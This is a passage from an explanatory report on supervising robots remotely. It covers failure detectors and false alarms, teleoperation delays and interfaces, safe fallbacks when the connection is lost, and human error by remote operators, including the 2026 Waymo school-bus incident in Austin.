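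Engineers can also combine detectors. FIPER, described in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025), raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its policy's actions are uncertain. It still predicted 91 percent of failures. Raising an alarm when either condition holds gives faster warnings but more false alarms. Römer and colleagues suggest this setting where a failure could endanger people or damage something expensive.

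### How many alerts are real

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts if failures are rare. Suppose a hospital's robots make 1,000 deliveries and 2 percent of them fail. A detector that catches 90 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of the successes would raise 67 alerts, 49 of them false.

| | Deliveries | Alerts | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20 | 18 | 2 |
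| Successes | 980 | 49 | 931 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 | 933 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts, or 27 percent, are real, and two failures go unnoticed. The arrangement may still be worthwhile, because answering 67 alerts at two minutes each would take a little over two hours. Watching every delivery one at a time would take 83 hours if each lasts five minutes.

The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how often the robot fails. If 20 percent of deliveries failed, the same detector would produce 180 real alerts and 40 false ones, so 82 percent of alerts would be real. A hospital that improves its robots without improving the detector will receive fewer alerts, but a larger share of them will be false.

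Raising a failure detector's threshold reduces false alarms and makes the detector miss more failures. Conformal prediction can help set the threshold, but its guarantee for detectors differs from its guarantee in KnowNo. KnowNo limits how often the correct option is missing from its prediction set, but not how many questions the robot asks. FAIL-Detect, Sentinel and SAFE set their thresholds from successful runs, which limits how often a successful run triggers an alarm but doesn't guarantee what share of failures they catch.

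The limit on false alarms also depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) built a detector in the style of SAFE and set its threshold to flag 5 percent of successful runs. On tasks it had not seen before, one version flagged an average of 26.5 percent of successful runs. At that rate, the hospital in the example would get about 260 false alerts instead of 49, and about one alert in 15 would be real.

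Even a correct alert is wasted if the operator cannot help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) addresses this problem for a robot exploring on its own. The robot learns from the results of earlier requests to predict whether an intervention would help, taking into account its surroundings and the operator's expertise.

### Why the alarm must come early

An alert that arrives after a robot has broken a cup may count as a correct detection, but it comes too late for the operator to prevent the damage. The time available must cover the detector's delay, the connection delay and the time the operator needs to understand the scene. In the Sentinel experiments, GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to judge a video, and a hospital robot moving at one meter per second would travel 14 meters in that time. Agia and colleagues accepted the delay because they used the model only for failures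 that did not need an immediate response.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured how long a failing attempt can still be saved. They stored the full state of a simulated robot at regular points and restarted it from those points more than 128,000 times. Sometimes they let the policy continue, and sometimes they ran a short recovery script that made the arm pause, put down anything it held and back away. One policy failed 66 times. Only 14 of those failures had a stored point from which continuing had at least an even chance of success. Allowing the script as well raised this to 34, and the last such point came at a median of step 64 out of 220.

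A detector that watched for lack of movement caught 88 percent of this policy's failures, but its alarm came at step 133 on average. The choice of detector only partly explains the missed chances to recover, since an alarm at a random moment would also have come too late for about 73 percent of the failures that continuing could have prevented. The study did not test human help or more capable recovery programs, so an operator who can regrasp an object may have more time than these figures indicate.

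The same study calculated how many false alarms would cancel the benefit of stopping failures early, if every alarm stops the robot and restarts the task. It assigned a penalty of 1 unit to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt. About 16 attempts failed for every 100 that succeeded. Stopping each failure at its first step would save about 0.23 units, or 3.6 in total. Each false alarm adds about 1.24 units, because it causes an extra reset and discards an attempt that was going well. Three false alarms per 100 successes would therefore cancel the savings, even if the detector caught every failure at its first step.

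The lack-of-movement detector wrongly flagged 7.25 percent of successes. Because its alarms came late and saved less time, it could break even only with a false alarm rate of about 1 percent or lower. With the two stronger policies, none of the detectors clearly saved time compared with never intervening, but a SAFE-style detector saved a little with a weakened policy that failed 34 percent of the time. In these simulations, a failure wastes only time. If a failure could injure a patient, a hospital would have good reason to accept many more false alarms.

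A failure detector can score high on accuracy even if its alarms come late. In many tests, a run ends as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failing run continues until the time limit. An alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps can then separate failures from successes without any information about the robot. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran such a timer on the same tests as published detectors. On a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block, the timer reached a balanced accuracy of 97 percent, while the detector FIPER reached 71 percent. On Sentinel's chair-pushing runs, the timer reached 90 percent and the best detector 95 percent, but 20 runs are too few to confirm that difference.

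Li and colleagues then confirmed the cause with 816 new simulated runs. When they changed only the rule for ending a run, so that runs stopped at success, the timer's balanced accuracy rose from 50 to 96.5 percent. The timer lost its advantage when they used a score that rewards early alarms, and it never significantly beat FIPER on that score. In a separate test of 1,248 runs, adding camera information to a detector that already used the robot's movements raised the AUC by only 0.35 percentage points. They conclude that cameras have not yet been shown to give useful early warning. A timer is still a simple way to detect a stuck robot, but it can't warn early because it has to wait until most successful runs would have finished.

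*ActProbe* (2026) tries to raise alarms sooner using only the policy's planned actions. Its score is based on how much successive plans conflict and how large the planned movement is. On unseen tasks, its AUC for early detection was 9 percent higher than competing detectors', and its alarms came before the failure was visible. It also reports that SAFE could not detect a failure until it happened. Gu and colleagues had written that SAFE could potentially detect failures beforehand, but in their physical examples the alarm came after the robot froze or the object slipped.

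### Errors made with confidence

The hardest failures to detect are those in which the policy is wrong but shows no sign of uncertainty. When the table-clearing robot heads for the sink with an empty gripper, the view looks much like that of a normal trip. Several policies trained on the same demonstrations may all propose the same movement, and each new plan is consistent with the last. Measures of unfamiliarity, disagreement and inconsistency can therefore all stay low.

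A policy's confidence in its own actions is a poor guide to when the robot should ask for help. Gu and colleagues tested whether the probabilities that OpenVLA assigned to its actions could separate failures from successes in simulation. The AUC was between 44 and 54 percent, depending on how they combined the probabilities, which is about as good as guessing. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that a separately trained predictor of uncertainty balanced task success against requests for help better than the spread of the policy's own action probabilities did. KnowNo has the same weakness. If its language model gives the metal bowl a probability of 0.95 and every other option falls below the cutoff, the robot puts metal in the microwave without asking. An 85 percent target allows such mistakes in up to 15 percent of scenarios.

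Probes have an advantage here because they learn from failures. In one simulated run, OpenVLA failed to grasp an object but still moved to place it, and SAFE raised an alarm. A vision-language model can also catch such errors by judging the result, though the one in Sentinel was slow. Checking the gripper's motor load right after the grasp would detect a missed object faster, but such checks work only if engineers know what to measure. A delivery robot that takes medicines to the wrong ward may drive smoothly, arrive on time and register the expected weight, and nobody may notice the error until a nurse reads the label.

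## How a person takes over from a distance

After an alert, the operator must connect to the right robot, understand its surroundings, take control without making it lurch, fix the problem and return control to the software. Meanwhile, the robot may be holding a cup of hot tea or standing in a doorway.

### One takeover, step by step

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HELP*, describe a setup in which two people supervise twelve robots. One walks among the robots, resets their workspaces and triggers takeovers with a portable keyboard. The other sits at a console with a virtual reality headset and does all the remote control. Suppose one of the robots clears tables and has just closed its gripper beside a cup. A takeover would go roughly like this:

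1. The person on the floor presses a key, or a program that predicts trouble raises an alert. Either may react too late or miss the problem.
2. The operator selects the robot, and the console sends the headset's movements to it. A mix-up here would leave the operator watching one robot and moving another.
3. The robot's camera view opens in the headset. The picture may freeze or arrive late.
4. The operator works out what went wrong. The empty gripper may be obvious, but a second cup behind the arm may be outside the picture.
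5. The robot deletes the movements that its policy had already planned and waits in standby until it is receiving the headset's data. If the data never arrive, it stays in standby with nobody controlling it.
6. The arm carries out the operator's movements. It may reach the limit of a joint or knock the cup over.
7. The operator checks the result, but a cup that looks secure may be slipping.
8. The operator returns control. In Zhai's setup, the operator finishes the attempt and the policy starts the next one in a fresh scene. A household robot would have to resume in the middle of its job, perhaps from a position unlike any in its training.

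The operator's hand and the robot's gripper rarely start in matching positions, which can make the robot lurch at step 5. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer robotics team, describes two ways to connect them. With absolute mapping, each hand position corresponds to one gripper position. This keeps movements continuous, but the gripper could jump across the table at takeover unless the operator first lines up their hand with it. With relative mapping, the gripper copies only changes in the hand's position. The operator can start from anywhere, and can disengage, move the hand back to a comfortable place and continue, but these resets add pauses.

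### What the operator supplies

Interfaces differ in how much of the movement a person has to supply. The table runs from the most to the least.

| Interface | What the person supplies | What the software does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset and hand controllers | Continuous head and hand movements | Converts them into joint movements | Tiring, and usually without touch |
| Leader arm | The angle of every joint, by moving a matching arm | Copies the angles | Needs special hardware for each type of robot |
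| Joystick or keyboard | Direction and speed, or one joint at a time | Turns each input into motor commands | Slow for an arm with many joints |
| Drawn path | A line on a map or camera image | Follows the line | Does not help with gripping |
| Chosen grasp | Where to take hold of an object, and from which side | Plans the reach and closes the gripper | Fails if the software can't carry out the grasp |
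| Multiple-choice answer | One selection | Everything else | Fails if the right answer is not listed |

Many systems combine interfaces. *LeHome* (2026), a simulator for household robots, lets a person control a mobile robot's arms with leader arms and its wheels with a keyboard or joystick. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026), Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues let one operator control a humanoid's upper body with a headset and its walking with pedals at the same time. The robot succeeded in every attempt to carry tools and in 80 percent of attempts to paint a surface, but it took much longer than a person working by hand.

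Controlling several parts of a robot at once saves time. The Maniformer team timed a robot picking an object off the floor and placing it on a table behind it, with 30 attempts per setup. The median time was 35.7 seconds when the operator controlled every body part with the hand controllers, switching between modes. It fell to 26.7 seconds when software moved the waist, and to 16.7 when the headset also steered the base and head. However, headsets are less suited to long shifts, because users in the team's tests felt discomfort after an average of 19 minutes with a headset, compared with 62 minutes with an ordinary screen.

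Delay matters less with higher-level commands because the robot makes the small corrections itself. Suppose that picking up a cup takes 20 corrections and the operator must wait for a new picture after each one. With a half-second delay, direct control adds 10 seconds of waiting, while choosing a grasp adds half a second. With a three-second delay, direct control adds a minute, while choosing a grasp adds three seconds. The chosen grasp remains valid as long as nobody moves the cup.

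Higher-level commands solve fewer problems than direct control. If dried juice has glued a cup to the table, an operator with direct control can twist it loose. An operator choosing from a menu of grasps may have no twisting movement available, and one who can only answer a multiple-choice question about which cup to take can't help. A service that has to handle unforeseen trouble therefore needs direct control or someone on site as a backup, even if simple answers resolve most requests.

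### How delays add up

A remote operator sees the robot as it was a moment ago, and each command reaches it a moment later. Round-trip latency is the time from sending a command to seeing its effect. A robot hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 25 cm during a half-second round trip. If the operator needs another 0.2 seconds to react, the hand travels 35 cm before it starts to slow down. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Tesla's remote staff may drive a car at up to 10 mph. At that speed, the car travels about 1.3 m in 0.3 seconds.

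The Maniformer team breaks the round trip into four parts:

round trip = command link + processing + slowest body part + video

If the command link takes 40 ms, processing 20, the gripper 150 and video 140, the total delay is 350 ms. Speeding up an arm that already responds in 60 ms would not shorten that delay on a task that also needs the slower gripper. Some of the team's smoothing filters took less than 0.01 ms to run but delayed certain movements by more than 200 ms, so engineers have to measure the delay in the movement itself rather than rely on a program's running time.

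*ExtremControl* (2026) estimates the delay between an operator's movements and the robot's by comparing them in the same video. Ten earlier systems for controlling humanoids had delays between about 178 ms and more than 700 ms. The paper's own system had a delay of 54 ms with wired motion capture and 64 ms with a wireless headset, partly because it gives each motor a target speed as well as a target position. In these demonstrations, the operator was close enough to the robot to appear on the same camera, so a long-distance connection would add to the delay.

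### Moving and waiting

Researchers studied delayed control in the 1960s, when they expected people on Earth to operate machines in space. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) found that in some conditions they could use measurements made without a delay to predict how long a task would take with one. In *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (1965), Ferrell reported that most operators spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they moved, waited for the picture to catch up, and then moved again.

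With this strategy, it is easy to estimate how much delay lengthens a task. In simplified form, the total time is *T* = *T*₀ + *N* × *D*, where *T*₀ is the time without delay, *N* is the number of waits and *D* is the round-trip delay. A task that takes 10 seconds without delay and has five waits takes 12.5 seconds with a half-second delay and 27.5 seconds with a 3.5-second delay.

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested the strategy with a more capable arm. He used videotape to delay the picture by 3.5 seconds. Three people were able to stack blocks, move a peg between holes and place a plate over a peg, and the time they took rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay affected precise positioning most, and positioning took up a larger share of each task than it did without delay.

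Delays of a fraction of a second also slow operators down. In the Maniformer study, operators had to move a simulated gripper to a target position and orientation, with ten attempts per condition. For a 2 cm target, the average time rose from about 13 seconds with no added delay to 26 with 200 ms and 62 with 800 ms. The extra time was about 65 times the added delay at 200 ms and 61 times at 800 ms, so it grew almost in proportion to the delay, as Ferrell's rule predicts. When the total delay was already below about 100 ms, reducing it further helped little.

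An operator can't wait out the connection delay when the object is moving. *ExtremControl* reports that operators could make a humanoid return and juggle ping-pong balls with a delay of only about 50 ms, and it considers these tasks beyond the reach of earlier, slower systems. Over a slower connection, a robot therefore needs to react by itself to catch a falling cup, though it can wait for an operator before picking one up from the floor.

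Operators can also slow down, but this only partly compensates for the delay. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a mobile robot more slowly as the delay grew, but still lost accuracy. The system can also scale down the operator's movements. If the gripper moves 3 cm for every 10 cm of hand movement, a hand speed of 0.5 m/s moves the gripper only 7.5 cm in half a second. In *Optimal Motion Scaling for Delayed Telesurgery* (2025), Lim, Richter and colleagues found that the best scale at a given delay differed between users, so a single setting would leave some operators slower or less accurate than necessary.

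Software can compensate for a short delay by predicting the operator's next movement. The humanoid controller in *GAE* predicts up to 100 ms ahead. On difficult simulated movements, this lowered the success rate only slightly, from 93.9 to 92.1 percent, but increased the average position error by about a quarter. Software can predict how a gesture will continue, but not when an operator will suddenly decide to stop.

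### Why delayed force can push the wrong way

Some leader arms and hand controllers push back when the robot touches something. If this feedback is delayed, it can make the contact worse. *Telerobotic system*, a US patent, describes how the user keeps moving the remote device forward while waiting to feel contact. Suppose an operator moves a gripper toward a shelf at 0.1 m/s and feels the contact half a second late. By then, the commanded position is 5 cm inside the shelf. If the arm behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter, it presses with 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg.

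When a remote gripper presses against a shelf and the force feedback arrives late, it pushes the operator's hand back and keeps pushing after the gripper has left the shelf. The operator pulls back too far, feels no contact and moves forward again. A real spring returns no more energy than someone puts into it, but delayed feedback resists too weakly on the way in and pushes too strongly on the way out, so it adds energy on every cycle. If friction and the operator's muscles can't absorb that energy, the swings grow and the system becomes unstable.

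Engineers can weaken the force feedback or show the force on a screen instead. They can also let the robot handle contact itself, since its own force sensors have no network delay. In the Maniformer tests, arms that yield to contact opened a door in all 30 attempts, while arms that hold rigidly to the commanded position succeeded in 83 percent. In sample runs, the peak force was 34.6 newtons with the yielding arms and 120.5 with the rigid ones. Both performed equally well at stacking blocks, which involves little resistance.

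### Missing senses and shared control

Remote operators lose much of the information a person has when reaching into a cupboard, such as the feel of the cup, its distance as judged with two eyes, and the sense that an elbow is about to hit the door. Black had to paint parts of his test objects black and white because viewers found depth hard to judge on a video screen. A headset with two camera views can restore some depth perception, but not touch. Operators of the household robot NEO use a headset and two hand controllers. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* attributes the robot's slow movements partly to operators relying on sight alone.

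Showing information on a screen doesn't guarantee that the operator will notice it. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), an operator tightened bolts by remote control with 95 percent success. In the only failure, the robot collided with itself and the operator didn't realize it, although the display showed the robot's whole posture.

Shared control gives some of the operator's work to software that has faster access to the robot's sensors. One method blends the operator's command *h* with the software's command *r* to give the robot a single command, *u* = *α* × *h* + (1 − *α*) × *r*, where *α* is the operator's share. Blending works well when the operator and the software are both aiming for the same cup. But if a vase is in the way and the operator steers left of it while the software steers right, an equal blend sends the robot straight into the vase.

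A safety filter avoids this problem by changing a command only if it is dangerous. For example, an arm that can brake at 1 m/s² must approach an object no faster than √(2 × 1 × distance) to stop in time. At a distance of 2 cm, that limit is 0.2 m/s, so the filter would reduce a command of 0.5 m/s but leave one of 0.1 m/s unchanged. A real filter would also need a margin for its own delay. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) places a filter between a headset operator's upper-body commands and the robot, because most whole-body controllers don't account for surrounding objects. Such a filter must still allow intended contact, such as pressing a switch.

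Software can also switch control entirely between the operator and a policy. *TEAR* (Zhang, Liu and Li, 2026) tested this with an arm that put toy ducks on a plate while the network connection repeatedly got worse and recovered. A program on the robot switched control based on the camera images and the quality of the connection. In ten attempts each, the operator alone succeeded every time, the policy alone five times and the combination nine times. The combination could reduce dependence on a poor connection, since it used the operator for only 27 percent of control steps, but its successful attempts took an average of 64 seconds, compared with 28 for the operator alone.

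### When the connection breaks

A robot can detect a broken connection with a watchdog timer, which restarts whenever a valid message arrives and triggers a fallback if it runs out. A short limit causes unnecessary stops, while a long one lets the robot act on old commands. Zhang and colleagues set theirs at 500 ms, after which their robot arm held its last target position. Holding the last command works when it sets a position, but a cart that held its last speed command from a joystick would keep driving.

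The video may fail while commands still get through, leaving the operator to steer from a frozen picture. Watching only for missing commands would not catch this, so the console also needs to check the age of the picture and stop sending movements when it is too old.

A robot that receives no new instructions may keep moving. *GAE* describes replacing the operator's movements with the robot's own current pose, in the expectation that this might stop it. A robot that was already walking or dancing sometimes carried on.

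Stopping a robot can also be dangerous, because cutting the power can make an arm drop its load or a two-legged robot fall over. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists the three types of stop in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on. Emergency stops generally have to use category 0 or 1, with exceptions where keeping the power on prevents another hazard.

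A safe fallback therefore depends on what the robot is doing. The table gives reasonable choices, but engineers would have to test them on the particular robot.

| Situation when the link fails | Danger of simply stopping | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Empty arm above a table | Small, unless the arm traps someone | Hold still with the power on |
| Arm holding a hot cup | The cup may fall or remain above a person | Lower it onto a clear surface, then let go |
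| Two-legged robot in mid-step | The robot may fall on someone | Put the foot down, stand and keep balancing |
| Cart in a fire door | The door can't close, or people can't escape | Move slowly to a known waiting place and alert staff |
| Arm supporting a person's weight | The person may fall if the arm goes limp | Keep supporting the person and call someone nearby |

Each fallback also needs a backup that relies on fewer working parts. The cart needs its map, laser scanner and motors to reach a waiting place. If the scanner fails, the cart should stop and sound an alarm. If the motors fail, someone has to push it, so staff need a way to release its brakes without the remote operator.

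In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) cut the connection to a two-legged robot in four ways, three times each. In all twelve trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed used in the relevant safety standard, would cover about 2.1 m during the slowest of these stops. The test is small, and a robot that fell in one of every ten such stops would still have a 28 percent chance of passing all twelve trials.

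A robot with one foot in the air generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still, and braking too hard can make it fall. Standing also depends on the robot's balancing software, and Ding and colleagues could not give a certified failure rate for that software. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which covers self-balancing machines, is listed as a committee draft and applies to industrial sites, not homes.

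From some positions, a humanoid can't stop safely. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) defines a position as stoppable if a fixed fallback program has at least a chosen probability of bringing the robot to a stable stance without a fall or a forbidden collision. The researchers ran the fallback in simulation from many moments of a task and trained a network to predict the result. The network can trigger a stop while the robot can still stop safely. Similarly, a hospital cart could check before entering a fire door that it can get out again without help.

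If the connection to the operator is lost or becomes very slow, the robot can finish its current movement alone, as a robot arm does in *Prompt2Auto* (2025). This is useful if the operator was performing a routine movement that the software has learned. It is riskier if the operator took over because the software had failed, since the same software would be back in control.

### Who has control

A lost message can leave a robot with nobody in control. Suppose an operator steers a cart partway through a fire door, presses "return control" and turns to another robot, but the message never arrives. The operator assumes the software is driving, but the software is still waiting for the operator's commands, so the cart stays in the doorway. If the operator and the software both send commands at once, the cart may swerve or jerk.

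Automatic switching creates more opportunities for such confusion. In *TEAR*, the program predicts only that control should change hands, so a false prediction while the operator is working gives control to the policy. A pause of 20 updates, about two-thirds of a second on the physical robot, prevents rapid switching. In ten simulated test runs, the predictor detected only two of the seven moments when an expert had switched control. People supervised the physical trials and switched control by hand four times. Zhang and colleagues measured success, time and operator use, but not whether the operator always knew who had control.

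A better design keeps a single record on the robot of who has control and changes it only after an explicit exchange. The operator offers to return control, the software confirms that it can continue, and the operator remains responsible until the confirmation appears on the screen. If it doesn't appear within a set time, the robot starts its fallback. The robot also needs to reject commands from an earlier session, or it might carry out several seconds of old joystick movements when the connection returns.

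People near the robot also need to know its state. A nurse may start pushing a stationary cart just as the operator regains the connection. Ding and colleagues require a person to reset the robot manually after every stop, so it can't start moving again as soon as the connection recovers. In Zhai and colleagues' setup, a reset command locks the robot before the person on the floor reaches into its workspace.

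## How remote operators make mistakes

A remote operator with a working connection and clear authority can still give a robot the wrong answer. The best-documented example comes from driverless cars. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, drove past a stopped school bus after a remote assistant wrongly told the car that the bus was not a school bus with active signals.

### The Austin school bus

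The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its first account in March. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had stopped at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up students on an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The weather was clear, and it was daylight. The Waymo car came from the opposite direction, and events unfolded in this order:

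1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane next to it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, traveling in the same direction as the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same.

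There was no crash. Investigators have not published what the agent saw, how long the agent looked, which answers were on the screen or why the car's software accepted the agent's answer. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey also asks whether the agent held a US driver's license and whether the picture was out of date. An ordinary delay is unlikely to explain the mistake, because Waymo's letter to Markey gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centers, and the stop arms were still out when the car moved. A frozen picture could have misled the agent, but nobody has reported one.

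A software fault that Waymo had already repaired doesn't obviously explain the January incident either. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the fault: cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way and drove on. Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, eight weeks before the incident.

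The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, despite the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The agency later added a March 25 incident to its investigation (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*). On November 9, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had worked, because most reported violations came after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

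Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States according to Education Week (2026). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was still perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against guessing the root cause before then. Research on human error suggests four ways an agent could misjudge such a scene, but any of them may have played no part in Austin.

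### Four ways to misjudge a scene

The agent joined the scene after it had been developing for some time. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) divides a person's grasp of a situation into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. In Austin, the three levels would be noticing the red lights, understanding that children were boarding and expecting one to step into the road. A driver who had followed the bus would have seen it slow down and put out its arms, but a remote agent may see only the last image.

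Remote operators need time to understand a scene. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the final moment. People placed the cars more accurately as the scenes got longer, up to a length of between 7 and 12 seconds. Their estimates of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Waymo says its typical interaction lasts "only seconds".

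The wording of the question can also narrow what the agent looks for. The question in Austin was two questions in one, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. It also did not mention that the car might drive on after a "No". An agent who was asked whether it was safe and legal to pass would have had more reason to look for children.

People can miss an obvious but unexpected object when they are searching for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in scans and inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty did not report seeing it. The experiment doesn't explain how someone could miss the signals they were asked to find.

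A third risk is automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to a machine's suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group classified about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 percent, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

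The question published from the Austin case did not suggest an answer, so automation bias can explain the case only if something else on the screen did, such as a label on the bus. The risk is clearer when software proposes a plan and asks a person to approve it, as Motional and May Mobility describe in their letters. A hospital robot that displays a path around a bed and asks "Proceed?" would create the same risk.

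Agents may also answer too fast. *The Speed-Accuracy Tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews a century of experiments in which people who decide faster generally make more errors. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and Motional also tracks how long its agents take to resolve a request. According to Waymo, its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies, and they sometimes send requests when they could confidently proceed without help. Agents may therefore get used to requests that turn out not to matter. Nobody has reported how quickly the agent in Austin answered or whether they felt any pressure.

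### Why people miss rare events

Operators who monitor robots continuously become less attentive when little happens, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, studied it after the British air force found that radar operators were missing submarines. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer that jumped forward once a second, like the hand of a clock. They had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, which happened twelve times in each half hour. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26 percent in the second and 28 percent in the last, so most of the decline happened within an hour. The decline largely disappeared when volunteers alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

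An operator can miss a robot closing its gripper on empty air, because it lasts only a moment and looks almost like normal operation. If the robot asks for help, the operator doesn't have to watch it continuously, but may still miss problems that are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did, partly because they gave up searching sooner. An operator who has approved a hundred safe plans in a row may likewise spend too little time inspecting the next one.

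### How skills fade

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that automation takes away the practice people need to step in when it fails. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to operators, who then get the hardest problems and little routine work to maintain their skills. As the system becomes more reliable, operators intervene less often, and each intervention requires more training.

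According to Motional's letter, about 90 percent of the company's remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026, the cars could get around most of these by themselves, and the share had fallen to about 6 percent. Motional does not give the number of interactions, so it is unclear whether its agents get less practice overall, but they handle a different mix of problems from the one earlier agents learned on.

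Skills fade at different rates. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out the next step and recognizing failed instruments. If remote operators are similar, practice with a joystick would help them less than practice diagnosing unfamiliar problems.

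### Shifts, training and testing

The letters that seven driverless vehicle companies sent Markey in February and March 2026, including Interiano's for Aurora, describe working conditions, and four give shift lengths.

| Company | Shift | Breaks | After a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four days in a row | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation | An investigation of the error, which may lead to changes in tools or procedures |
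| May Mobility | 8 hours 15 minutes, including breaks | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus a 30-minute lunch | A simulation of the event and individual counseling, or dismissal if the problem is severe or persists |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus a 30-minute lunch | Removal from duty for coaching |
| Waymo | Typically 9 hours, including nights | Agents may log out when tired | Immediate loss of certification until the agent completes retraining |

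May Mobility's 75-minute limit is the most specific rule on breaks, but Mackworth's volunteers got worse after half an hour. Aurora's long shifts include nights. *Shift Work, Safety and Productivity* (Folkard and Tucker, 2003) puts the risk of injury about 30 percent higher on night shifts than on morning shifts, though that figure comes mostly from industrial work. Aurora also provides fatigue training and time off for tired staff.

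Training at Motional takes about 60 days and includes classroom lessons, practice on a closed course and supervised work. Waymo tests applicants for color blindness and spatial recognition, certifies agents separately for each type of request and trains them on recordings of real events. It recertifies them every six months, and team leads coach them monthly using a sample of their past answers. In 2025, the testing company TÜV SÜD audited this program and found that it followed the industry's guidelines, but the audit doesn't show how often agents answer correctly.

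No company has published that figure. Markey asked each company to describe any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional reported none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, with Waymo replying five weeks after the Austin incident. Koopman notes that the reports of illegal passing come mainly from Austin because buses there carry enforcement cameras. If a remote operator gave a wrong answer to a robot in a hospital corridor, there would usually be no such independent record.

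Much less is public about the people who supervise other kinds of robots. In 2025, the news site Rest of World reported on workers in Manila who look after shelf-stocking robots in Tokyo. Slashdot's summary, *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, says that about 60 people at Astro Robotics monitor the machines, step in about 4 percent of the time and earn $250 to $315 a month. It does not specify whether the 4 percent refers to minutes or tasks. The robots work in the back rooms of more than 300 shops. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* quotes the report's description of a worker who puts on a headset and uses joysticks to recover a dropped can. The job combines round-the-clock monitoring with occasional manual control, so it exposes workers to both the vigilance decrement and the loss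 of skill.

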